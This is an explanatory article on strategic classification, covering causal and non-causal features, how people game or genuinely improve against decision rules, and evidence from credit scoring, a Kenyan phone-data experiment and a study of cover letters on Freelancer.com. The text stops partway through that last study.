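# Causal and non-causal features in decision rules: how people can satisfy a classifier without improving the outcome it predicts

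## What makes a feature causal, and why do decision rules use features that are not?

Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies often use decision rules to make decisions about people. A decision rule is a procedure, usually learned from past data, that computes a score from a person's recorded features and bases a decision on that score. The score, Ŷ, predicts a real-world outcome, Y, that the institution cares about but cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay or how well an applicant can program. A person whose score passes a threshold gets the loan or the interview.

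A feature is causal if changing it would change the outcome, directly or through other features. A non-causal feature also predicts the outcome, but changing it would not change the outcome. Podimata's 2025 survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, divides features in the same way. In a common example from credit scoring, which also appears in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), someone opens dummy credit card accounts and gets a better credit score but is no more able to repay a loan. Researchers call this kind of change "gaming", without necessarily blaming anyone for it, and use "improvement" for a change that makes the outcome itself better.

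The running example in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) is a firm that uses both kinds of feature to screen applicants for software jobs. The firm fits a rule to its historical data, in which the people invited to interview often had a master's degree in software engineering, or had taught themselves and were very active on GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. Studying for the degree teaches people software engineering. GitHub activity is mostly a result of programming skill, since people who can program well make a lot of commits (saved changes to code). But an applicant can also install a tool that generates commits automatically every day, which teaches them nothing about programming.

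### Three ways to be correlated with an outcome

It helps to draw these claims as arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. In the hiring case the drawing is a short chain:

degree → skill → GitHub activity

A degree and GitHub activity are both correlated with skill, the degree as a cause and GitHub activity as an effect. Changing a variable from outside can change its effects but not its causes. So earning a degree can raise skill and, through skill, GitHub activity, but adding commits with an automatic tool doesn't raise skill.

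A feature can also be correlated with the outcome when neither affects the other, because something else affects both. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give a lending example. Income might be a cause of repayment, while education might predict repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status:

education ← socioeconomic status → repayment

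Education is a disputable example of a non-causal feature. If a degree raises earnings, and earnings help people repay, then education is an indirect cause of repayment. A clearer example is the number of books in a family's home, which is highly correlated with a child's success at school. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine an admissions office that scores applicants on this number, and parents who respond by filling an attic with unread books. Probably something about the household, perhaps an interest in learning, leads to both the books and the good marks, and buying unread books does not create it.

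A feature is causal only relative to some outcome, and we can be wrong about which causes which. For example, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that skilled people may contribute more to open-source software (code that anyone may read and help write), or that contributing may make people skilled. Extra contributions raise an applicant's skill only in the second case. Probably both happen to some extent, so GitHub activity is best described as largely, but not entirely, an effect of skill.

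### Seeing a value and setting it

A structural causal model turns such a drawing into equations. Each variable gets one equation, which states how the variable is produced from its direct causes and from a noise term standing for everything the model leaves out. Miller and colleagues use a three-variable model that fits the hiring case well. Let X be an applicant's formal training, Y their skill and Z their GitHub activity, each measured so that zero is the average:

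X := U₁

Y := X + U₂

Z := Y + U₃

The three U's are independent, normally distributed noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. U₂ represents influences on skill other than training, such as talent or years of tinkering at home. U₃ represents influences on GitHub activity other than skill, such as enthusiasm for sharing code. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we cannot rearrange the equation as we could in algebra.

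An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(Z = z) for it. P(Y | Z = z) is the distribution of skill among people who *happen to have* GitHub activity z, while P(Y | do(Z = z)) is the distribution that would result if something *set* people's activity to z.

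In this model, activity predicts skill but does not affect it. Among applicants observed with activity z, average skill is 2z/3. If everyone's activity were set to z, average skill would be 0 for every z, because Z does not appear in the equation for Y. For training, average skill is x both among applicants observed with training x and when everyone's training is set to x.

If the firm knows only that an applicant has Z = 0, its best prediction of their skill is 0. Suppose the applicant then installs a commit generator that raises Z to 3. A rule that scores people on Z alone now predicts a skill of 2, about 1.4 standard deviations above average, but the applicant's skill has not changed. If they instead add 2 units of training, their skill and GitHub activity both rise by 2, and the score rises by 4/3. A rule based on an effect of skill can therefore reflect real improvement, though here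 the score rises by only two thirds as much as skill does.

Seeing that someone has training and setting their training lead to the same prediction of skill only because the model has no shared cause of training and skill. If determined people both finish degrees and learn a great deal on their own, degree holders will be more skilled than their degrees alone made them. The degree is still a causal feature, but the correlation overstates how much getting one would improve an applicant's skill.

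### Why prediction favours effects

Decision rules are usually learned by choosing the rule with the smallest prediction error on past data. That error depends only on which values occur together, not on what would happen if someone changed one of them, and different causal relationships can produce the same pattern of values. For example, if skill and contributions are the only two variables and have a straight-line relationship with normally distributed noise, the data can be identical whether skill produces contributions or contributions produce skill. The fitted rule is then the same in both cases, but an applicant who responds to it by contributing more would become more skilled only if contributions produce skill.

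Effects also tend to be good predictors. In the three-variable model one can work out the best possible prediction of skill from each set of features, and the variance of the error that remains:

| Features the firm records | Best prediction of skill | Remaining error variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Training (X) | X | 1 |
| GitHub activity (Z) | 2Z/3 | 2/3 |
| Both | (X + Z)/2 | 1/2 |

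A firm that could record only one feature would do better with GitHub activity, an effect of skill, than with training, a cause of it. Training is only one contributor to skill and carries no information about U₂, the talent and tinkering. GitHub activity depends on skill itself, so it reflects every contributor, including those the firm can't record. If the firm can record both features, the best rule weights them equally.

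These numbers depend on the noise, and training would be the better predictor if GitHub activity were a much noisier sign of skill. The gap can also be far wider than in the table. In another invented example from König and colleagues, a degree raises an applicant's chance of being qualified only from 45 to 55 percent, while GitHub activity matches qualification exactly among applicants without a degree.

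Effects are also often easier to record than causes. A programmer's commit count is on a public web page, but it is harder to find out how much they learned at university or taught themselves as a teenager. Medical screening is similar. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) consider a hospital that wants to keep out visitors who probably have Covid and have no recent test. Vaccination lowers the risk of infection, while symptoms are an effect of infection that staff can ask about at the door. Visitors can hide a cough with cough drops without curing the infection, but a rule that ignored coughs for that reason would miss infected people who hadn't taken any. If visitors aren't trying to get past the rule, using symptoms improves the hospital's predictions.

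### Recorded values and true values

A decision rule never receives a person's income. It receives a number on a form, and that number is itself an effect of the income, along with typing errors, rounding and sometimes lies. The drawing for a loan application is therefore

recorded income ← true income → repayment

which is the shared-cause pattern again. True income is a causal feature. Recorded income, strictly speaking, is not: overwriting the number on the form changes the score and leaves the applicant's ability to repay where it was. A raise at work changes true income, and both the record and the ability to repay follow.

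The same goes for the degree, since falsely listing one on a CV doesn't teach anyone software engineering. The disagreement over whether GitHub activity causes skill may also arise because some people mean the work and others mean the commit count. Writing code for a real project is practice, which may well cause skill. That practice normally raises the commit count, but a script can raise it without any practice.

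Calling income or a degree a causal feature of a rule is therefore a simplification. It is harmless where the record closely follows the true value, for instance because the lender gets payslips from the employer or the firm checks degrees with the university. Where nobody checks, people can still game a rule through the records, even if the rule is built entirely on causes of the outcome.

### Where the idea comes from

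Economists studied this problem long before machines scored job applicants. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described, and that economic forecasting was therefore hopeless. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after it is published.

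The best-known statement is Charles Goodhart's, which, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, began as a throwaway remark about monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Goodhart said that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it to control something. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that the law is about genuine regularities that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, GitHub activity was correlated with programming skill while employers were not scoring it. People often misread the law as a warning about flukes in the data.

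A year later, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas made an argument close to the distinction between seeing and setting. The large economic models of the time forecast well over short periods, and governments wanted to use them to compare policies. Lucas argued that accurate forecasts were no evidence that the models could do this, because their equations summarise people's decisions, and people decide differently under a different policy. In one of his examples, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. While average inflation stays constant, the data show a steady relationship between higher inflation and higher output. If a government acts on this relationship by raising inflation permanently, firms will come to expect the higher inflation, and there will be no lasting extra output.

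In lending, *Graphical models of applicants for credit* (Hand, McConway and Stanghellini, 1997) fitted graphical models to a large dataset on unsecured personal loans to trace the paths by which some variables influence others, whereas an ordinary credit score gives only a total. *A Discrete Variable Chain Graph for Applicants for Credit* (Stanghellini, McConway and Hand, 1999) then modelled 15 variables, treating default, early repayment and failure to take up an offered loan together. Miller and colleagues describe the 1997 paper as an early recognition that changing a causal feature differs from changing a non-causal one.

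Machine learning researchers came to the subject late because the field's standard theory assumed that a model does not affect the data it is applied to. In a 2016 conference paper, Hardt and colleagues gave the problem its usual form in machine learning, as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may alter their features at a cost. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected Contestant's best response is to make the lowest-cost change that brings acceptance, provided the cost is less than 2. Jury is scored on whether it classifies people correctly according to their *original* features, so every alteration counts as gaming and nobody can become better qualified. Miller and colleagues added causal structure to the model in 2020, so that the same response could count as gaming or as improvement depending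 on its effect on the outcome Y.

Since then, a wider field called performative prediction has come to cover any case where using a model changes the data it is later applied to. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) presents manipulation of a classifier as an instance of Goodhart's law, but argues against treating the whole field as Goodhart's law under a new name. Goodhart also returned to the question in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a rule fitted to unmanipulated data and then applied to people who can alter their recorded features at a cost.

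## Why does a rule accept people whose outcome has not changed?

Decision makers learn what a score indicates about a person from past data on people who had no reason to change their features. The hiring firm learned what GitHub activity indicates from applicants who had never thought of installing a commit generator, and it now applies the same rule to applicants who have thought of it.

Most models of the problem share an order of events. Podimata describes it as a game in which the institution moves first, and a causal model adds the last step:

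1. The institution fits a rule to past data and commits to using it.
2. People learn the rule, or at least something about it.
3. Each person makes the change to their features that pays best, which may be no change at all.
4. The institution scores the new features and accepts or rejects the person.
5. The person's outcome follows from its own causes, and the institution finds out later, if it ever does.

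The change in the third step is the person's best response. Miller and colleagues write x for the person's current features, a for a change to them, f for the rule and c(a; x) for the cost of the change. The person picks the a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

The cost can include money, time and the risk of getting caught. The benefit f(x + a) may be the score itself, for example when a lender charges less interest for every extra point, or a fixed reward for passing a threshold. The formula does not include the outcome Y. An applicant who enjoys learning has a lower cost of training, but one who cares only about getting the interview has no reason to prefer training to any other change that raises the score by the same amount at the same cost.

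In the fifth step, we treat the change as an intervention and recompute the outcome Y with that person's own noise terms. The result is a counterfactual, namely the skill this applicant would have after the change, with the same talent and the same years of tinkering. The score does not enter the calculation because these models have no arrow from the score to skill.

### Two ways to gain a point

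In the three-variable hiring model, the firm's best prediction of skill is (X + Z)/2, where X is training and Z is GitHub activity. Take an applicant who is exactly average in everything and wants one more point of score:

| | Training (X) | Skill (Y) | GitHub activity (Z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding 1 unit of training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After generating 2 units of activity | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

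One unit of training raises both features, so the score rises by exactly as much as skill does. The generator raises only Z, which has a weight of one half, so the applicant needs two units of it to raise the score by the same amount.

The score in the last row is calculated correctly. Before anyone adapted, applicants with average training and an activity of 2 had an average skill of 1. On average, half of their extra activity came from talent and tinkering, and half from enthusiasm for sharing code. The applicant with the generator now has the same record as these people, so they get the same score.

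The applicant takes whichever route raises the score in less time. Suppose that a unit of generated activity takes 20 hours to set up and disguise, and a unit of training takes 200 hours. Raising the score by one point then takes 40 hours with the generator and 200 with training, so the applicant uses the generator. The applicant would train instead if a unit of training took less than 40 hours. Training can therefore be the faster route even when a unit of it takes longer than a unit of fake activity, because it raises both features.

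That comparison assumes the applicant knows that better programmers also make more commits. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, point out that earlier models had people maximise f(x + a) as if changing one feature left the others alone. If a unit of training takes 30 hours, an applicant who reasons like this expects only half a point from it. They think a full point would take 60 hours of training, so they choose the generator, which takes 40. An applicant who takes the extra commits into account expects a full point from 30 hours of training and chooses that instead.

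Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, prove the general version. If costs are proportional to the size of the change, a person can do no better than to change only the feature with the largest total effect on the score per unit of cost, counting its effects through other features. If each further change to a feature costs more than the last, people spread their effort across features. With standard quadratic costs and both features equally hard to change, the average applicant would add 0.8 units of training and 0.4 units of generated activity. The score would rise by 1 and skill by 0.8, so the applicant would have both gained skill and gamed the rule.

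### Who responds to a threshold

Suppose the firm now invites everyone who scores at least 1, and each applicant values an interview at 40 hours of effort. Because the generator takes 40 hours per point, it is worth using only for applicants who start less than one point below the threshold, and they stop as soon as they reach it. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, derive this pattern for linear rules when effort is proportional to the change. The people who move form a band just below the threshold, and its width is the value of acceptance multiplied by the largest score increase that one unit of effort can produce.

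In the hiring model, 21 percent of applicants pass before anyone adapts, and their average skill is 1.69. Afterwards, 50 percent pass, and their average skill is 0.98. The 29 percent who used the generator all score exactly 1, but their average skill is still 0.47. About a quarter of them have a skill above 1, and for them the generator makes up for records that understated their skill. The firm would have been wrong to reject these applicants, but it cannot tell them apart from the others who used the generator.

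Real people seldom know the full rule, as Podimata notes, and they can respond badly even when they do. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports an experiment in which 100 online participants helped a relative prepare a college application by dividing ten hours between two or four features, such as a CV and a cover letter. Every participant saw a bar chart of the rule's feature weights. Of the 52 participants shown roughly equal weights, 35 found a best split, compared with 6 of the 48 shown unequal weights. In the hardest version, 18 of 24 people put time into the least important feature, where any time was wasted.

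People who misjudge the weights in this way may stop short of the threshold or work harder than they need to. These mistakes don't always help the institution. If most of the people who stop short are qualified, it loses more good applicants than it would if everyone responded perfectly. Efthymiou and colleagues find that people who are unsure of the rule put more effort into features that they expect to count for a lot and are confident about, and these need not be the causal ones. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the best response with a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and odds. The best response therefore helps show which changes a rule encourages, but it is a poor predictor of what any one person will do.

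### Improvement on average

To judge a rule as a whole, Miller and colleagues define the improvement it induces as

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y before]

where E is the average over the whole population. If I(f) is above zero, they say that the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise that it incentivises gaming. When everyone in the band uses the generator, I(f) is 0. Suppose instead that the firm finds a way to block generators and that a unit of training takes 40 hours. The same 29 percent of applicants then train until they reach the threshold, and I(f) is 0.15. The figure is small because it includes the 71 percent who do nothing.

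Because I(f) is an average, it can be positive even when some of the people a rule newly accepts have not improved. If half of the band trains and the other half still manages to use a generator, I(f) is about 0.08, so the rule counts as incentivising improvement although half of the newly accepted applicants have learned nothing. I(f) can also be positive when some people end up worse off than they started. The definition classes any value at or below zero as gaming, so a rule based on something nobody can change, such as year of birth, counts as incentivising gaming even though nobody responds to it.

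Miller and colleagues also define I(f; x), the average improvement among people who start with features x. This measure separates applicants near the threshold from those far below it, but still averages over people with identical records. The averaging doesn't matter in the hiring model, because a unit of training adds one unit of skill for everyone. In reality, the same course may teach one person much more than another.

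A rule that induces a lot of improvement can also be inaccurate. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives an example with two groups, one that already has the good outcome and one that does not. Half of the second group would reach the good outcome by changing their causal features, but the other half would not, because of causes they cannot change. The rule that produces the most improvement leads everyone in the second group to make the change and accepts them all, including the half whose outcome stays bad. The most accurate rule makes acceptance not worth the effort for anyone in the second group, so it classifies everyone correctly but nobody in that group improves.

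### When scoring a proxy makes people better

It would be convenient if one could tell whether a rule induces gaming by checking it for non-causal features. Miller and colleagues show with an example that this does not work. Their firm ignores training completely and scores applicants on GitHub activity alone, so that f = Z, and every extra point is worth having. An applicant can change training by a₁ and activity by a₂, at a cost of

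½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how hard it is to change each feature alone. C₁₂ determines how the two changes interact. If it is negative, making both changes together takes less effort than making them separately. The numbers are scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

The applicant maximises a₂ minus this cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0

C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1

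and the solution is a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁. Skill rises by as much as training does, so I(f) = −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is negative, people become more skilled in response to a rule that gives training no weight.

For example, let C₁₁ and C₂₂ both be 1.25 and let C₁₂ be −0.75. The best response is to add 0.75 units of training and 1.25 units of activity, at a cost of 0.63. Adding the same activity without the training would cost 0.98. This could describe a programming course whose students publish their exercises on GitHub, so they add commits as they learn. Economists call two such actions complements.

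C₁₂ can also be positive, perhaps because time spent on a GitHub profile takes away from time for studying. If C₁₂ is +0.75, an applicant's best response is to cut training by 0.75 units, so the rule makes applicants less skilled. If C₁₂ is zero, applicants change only their GitHub activity, and their skill does not change. The causal graph is the same whether C₁₂ is negative, zero or positive.

Yan and colleagues get a similar result without complementary costs when people take knock-on effects into account. In their example, a unit of skill raises the proxy by α units, training and changing the proxy directly are equally hard, and people have a fixed budget of effort for both. If the rule scores only the proxy, people put α times as much effort into training as into changing the proxy directly. With α = 1, as in the hiring model, they split their effort equally, and skill rises by half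 as much as the proxy does. Nearly all the effort goes into training when α = 10 and into changing the proxy directly when α = 0.1. They suggest this is why admissions committees can rely on recommendation letters. A letter is an effect of research ability, but applicants cannot easily alter it except by doing better research.

Combining several measures can also make real improvement more rewarding than gaming the measures. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only one of the marks counts, students gain more from an hour of cheating or copying than from an hour of studying. But if the grade is the average of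 the two marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5.

This works only if gaming is not too easy compared with studying. Suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A student can then get the same marks in 40 minutes, by cheating for 20 and copying for 20, so no weighting of test and homework makes studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever no such substitute exists, some weighting makes people put all their effort into the activity the evaluator wants.

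Whether GitHub activity is a bad thing to score depends on how hard it is to fake. If a convincing commit history took as long to fabricate as programming takes to learn, the firm could use it without much worry. Removing GitHub activity from the score would end the temptation to fake it, but would double the error variance of the firm's predictions. Knowing how hard a feature is to fake is not enough to design rules that reliably induce improvement, since Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can do so must have worked out which features are causal.

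### How adaptation changes the data

Once people respond to a rule, the data from which the firm learned it may no longer describe its applicants. The response can change how common each combination of features is, how skilled the people with a given combination are, or both. If only the first changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, the rule's predictions remain correct on average for each combination. Horowitz and Rosenfeld work out which kinds of response lead to which kinds of change.

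**Only non-causal features change.** In this case, both the share of applicants with a given record and their average skill change. The new average depends on how many of the people who now have that record started with each of the old ones. This is how 29 percent of applicants come to have a score of 1 and an average skill of 0.47. Collecting more data on adapted applicants does not help the firm separate them, because people who started with different records now have the same one. But a firm that has the old data and knows the costs of changing each feature can work out which applicants will change their records and how, and therefore the average skill of those who will score 1.

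If people change only causal features, the rule uses only those features, and they are independent of the unrecorded causes of the outcome, the result is covariate shift. For example, if the firm scores training alone, applicants who raise their training to 1 because of the rule have an average skill of 1, the same as applicants who already had that level of training, so the firm's predictions remain accurate.

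If people who train more also teach themselves more, the firm can overestimate applicants who train only because its rule rewards training. For example, people with a training of 1 might originally have had an average skill of 1.5. Applicants who start at average training and average skill, and train only because of the rule, reach the same training with an average skill of 1. They have improved, but their average skill is still 0.5 lower than the firm predicts from their training.

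When a rule uses both causal and non-causal features, the result generally lies between pure covariate shift and pure concept shift. Where it lies depends on how people who now share a record differ in the unrecorded causes of their outcomes. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's model, the non-causal features are correlated with those unrecorded causes but are not effects of the outcome. In the hiring model, however, GitHub activity rises when skill does. Applicants who respond to the rule (X + Z)/2 by training therefore end up with exactly the average skill that their new score predicts, so the shift is purely covariate.

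Shrivastava and colleagues assume that people's outcomes can change when they adapt, but that the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. Anyone who moves to a better-looking record would then become as qualified, on average, as the people who already had it. In these results, that is true of the applicants who train, but for those with the generator the assumption gives an average skill of 1 when it is really 0.47.

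Horowitz and Rosenfeld compared learning methods on real records of card transactions and social-network users, with simulated responses and outcomes. On the card data, ordinary learning was 67 percent accurate once people responded. A method that accounted for changes in features but treated outcomes as fixed reached 78 percent, and one that accounted for changes in both features and outcomes reached 87 percent.

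In the social-network data, one causal feature improved the outcome up to a point and worsened it beyond that. Few people in the original data had passed that point, so increasing the feature always seemed to help. The method that assumed fixed outcomes led people to pass it, which turned a good outcome into a bad one for 7 percent of them. Its accuracy would have been 91 percent if outcomes had stayed fixed, but it was actually 84 percent. Retraining from scratch on each new round of adapted data did not reliably help, and on this dataset accuracy fell over time.

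## How much of this has been observed with real people and real rules?

Most results so far come from models in which the researcher decides how people respond and how their responses affect the outcome. Even Horowitz and Rosenfeld, who used real card and social-network records, had to simulate the responses. With real people, researchers have to observe both. Institutions routinely record features, so researchers can show fairly easily that features have changed. Showing that the outcome has not changed is much harder. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and only months or years later. Even then, it cannot observe what would have happened without the change.

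Researchers therefore often use a weaker test. They compare people with the same score and check whether those who reached it through a proxy do worse afterwards, as the applicants with the commit generator would in the hiring model. If they do, the score overstated how well they would do, but they may still have improved. Someone who improved by half as much as their score rose would also do worse than the score predicts.

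### Borrowed credit histories

In the United States, a credit card holder can name someone else as an authorised user, who can spend on the card but does not have to pay the bill. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve study, explains how this became a way to raise a credit score. Since 1975, federal rules have required lenders who consider credit histories to count accounts on which the applicant is a spouse's authorised user. Women had complained that joint accounts were reported only in their husbands' names, which left them unable to get credit. But lenders generally report all authorised users to the credit bureaus without identifying which are spouses, so a scoring model cannot distinguish spouses from other users. The account's whole history also goes onto a new user's record, so someone can acquire many years of on-time payments as soon as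 they are added.

From 2007, companies sold places on other people's credit accounts. For a fee, they found an account holder who would add the customer as an authorised user, and the account holder got a share of the fee. The account then appeared on the customer's credit record, but the customer received neither a card nor the account number, so they couldn't spend anything on it.

Avery and colleagues estimated how much such a credit line could raise a score, using 232,467 real credit records from June 2003 and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. The model's scores are percentiles, so a person with a score of 25 ranks above about a quarter of the population. The researchers added an imaginary account to every record, with an opening date of March 1987, a $15,000 limit and no late payments, and recomputed the scores.

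With the extra account, the average score rose by 6.9 points. Among people whose own oldest account was less than two years old, it rose by 22.4 points, from 37.9 to about 60. More than a quarter of the 56,000 subprime borrowers (those whose scores count as high-risk) moved up to the next category, but only 7.9 percent of the subprime borrowers who had been delinquent at least twice in the past two years did. So the extra account mostly helps people lenders know little about, and does much less for people who have recently failed to pay.

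These figures show how many points the rule would give people who bought a very good account, but not how many people bought one or whether the buyers repaid their loans. People who already had authorised-user accounts gained far less from them, about half a point on average.

The same records also show why a lender might want to use authorised-user accounts. Avery and colleagues fitted their model with and without these accounts and checked how well each version predicted repayment on new accounts that people opened for themselves. On a standard measure of how well a score separates good payers from bad ones, the two versions scored 57.1 and 57.0 respectively. The improvement was generally larger among people with few accounts or short histories, who also have the most to gain from buying an account.

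Avery and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the shared-cause pattern. A husband who pays his bills on time may support his wife financially, or one of them may manage the money for both. In either case, she is likely to repay her own loans too. A stranger who rents out an old account does neither. The records date from 2003, before the companies appeared, so the small gain in accuracy comes from a time when people shared cards for other reasons.

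### Do people with borrowed histories repay?

More recently, researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison used 16 years of credit data to follow young adults after their scores had gone up, according to the personal finance site Money (2026). About 16 percent of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010. Being an authorised user on a relative's card raised a young person's first score by 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the account. These are points on the ordinary American scale, where the national average is 715, not the percentiles used in the Federal Reserve study.

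Authorised users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than other people with the same initial score. Among those with long inherited histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. The scores of authorised users came down after a few years, but by then some had already borrowed on good terms. Authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely than people without the boost to get a car loan approved, and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage.

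This is the best evidence from lending that a score can mean less when part of it comes from a proxy. It measures actual delinquency, and the gap is widest among the people who inherited the most. But it compares only people with the same score. Suppose an authorised user starts at 700 and would have started at 670 without the relative's card. We would expect this person to repay like others who start at 670 if the inherited history contained no information, and like others at 700 if it were as informative as a history of their own. The extra delinquency shows that they repay like people who start somewhere below 700, but Money does not give the delinquency rates at 670 and 700 that we would need to work out how far below.

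Having the card may also change how a young person handles money, for better or worse. A teenager who shares a card with a careful parent may learn to pay on time. The comparison cannot separate this effect from differences that already existed between families.

Bach, Campa and colleagues, in *Born to be Subprime*, also find that an inherited credit history raises a young person's first credit score. In their data, the inherited history affects later outcomes only through that first score, which has lasting effects on outcomes such as having a mortgage. They describe first scores as very persistent, while the Rice and Wisconsin researchers saw the authorised users' advantage shrink. Both can be true, because only part of a first score is inherited, and people still have their mortgage after the score that helped them get it has fallen.

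The families may not have been trying to fool a lender. Avery and colleagues note that people have long used authorised-user status to help the young learn to manage credit, and a parent may just want their child to have a card for emergencies. Other parents do it for the score. Fortune (2023) describes TikTok as flooded with influencers who recommend adding children to a parent's card to build "generational wealth", and reports that some card issuers accept authorised users of any age. The effect on the score is the same either way, and credit records don't include the reason a user was added.

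People can also respond to a credit score by becoming more reliable. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, by Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, reports a field experiment with over 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Some of them were sent messages saying that they could view their FICO score, a widely used American credit score. Their late payments fell and their scores rose. Lenders want the score to predict whether people will pay on time, so this counts as improvement.

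Products that promise a better score have worked less well. With a credit-builder loan, the borrower usually makes the payments first and receives the money at the end, to build a history of punctual payment. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues randomly encouraged some people to take one. On average, the loan had no effect on their scores, and it caused some borrowers to fall behind on loans they already had, apparently because they could not afford another monthly payment. For these borrowers, trying to change a feature made the outcome worse.

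### Paying people to look rich

Credit records can't show what people would do if they knew exactly how a rule worked. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them based on those records. The app imitated digital credit, a type of small loan common in East Africa for which lenders compute credit scores from data such as borrowers' calls and texts.

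The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. They then used these data to fit rules that predicted characteristics such as income, or intelligence as measured by Raven's matrices, a test of pattern puzzles. This is how a lender would normally build a rule.

They then measured how hard each feature was to change by offering people randomly assigned payments for particular changes, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. A feature is easy to manipulate if a small payment produces a large change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Texts, which cost little to send, changed more than calls. Simple features, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complicated ones, such as how much a person's talk time varied.

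With these costs, the researchers could fit a second set of rules that allowed for people's responses. Suppose a rule gives its only feature the weight β, and changing that feature by a costs a person ½ca². The person's best response is to raise the feature by β/c, which raises their score by β²/c. Ordinary fitting chooses the β that best predicts the outcome from the features people have when nothing is at stake. Björkegren and colleagues instead chose the weights that would predict best after everyone had made their best response.

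If c were the same for everyone, the response would do no harm in this simple case, because all scores would rise by the same amount and the institution could subtract it. The harm arises when c differs between people. With β = 2, a person with c = 1 gains 4 points and a person with c = 4 gains only 1, which opens a gap of 3 points between two people who may have the same income. If the institution halves the weight to 1, they gain 1 point and 0.25 points, and the gap shrinks to 0.75. Halving the weight removes three quarters of the distortion while keeping some of the information in the feature. This is why the adjusted rules put less weight on features that people can easily change, without having to drop them.

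Finally, Björkegren and colleagues offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about ten US dollars at the time, if the app classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners. The researchers varied how much they told participants about the rule. When participants learned how it worked, the ordinary rules lost on average 23 percent of their predictive performance, and the adjusted rules lost about 8 percent. The researchers conclude that an institution in this setting could publish its rule and lose less than 8 percent of its predictive performance.

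Sending more texts for a week does not make anyone richer or better at pattern puzzles, so a participant who got a higher score for income or intelligence that way had gamed the rule. The researchers avoided the problem that made the credit data hard to interpret, but they did so by choosing outcomes that phone use could hardly affect. Their model leaves out features that cause the outcome.

The experiment is also limited evidence of how much borrowers would change their behavior to get a real loan, where the stakes are higher and the lender usually keeps its formula secret. Björkegren and colleagues mention a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account. People there seem to be responding to lenders' rules already. But savings can also help someone repay, so some of that response may be improvement.

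### Cover letters after ChatGPT

A feature is sometimes useful because people can change it. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a demanding action can reveal ability if able people find it easier than others do. Employers can then learn something from the action even if it doesn't affect how well anyone works. Writing a careful job application may be such an action, but large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have made it almost effortless.

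*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short remote jobs. Each bid consists of a price and a short letter. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a letter for a particular job with one click. Employers cannot see who used it. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, including click data showing how long people spent on each application.

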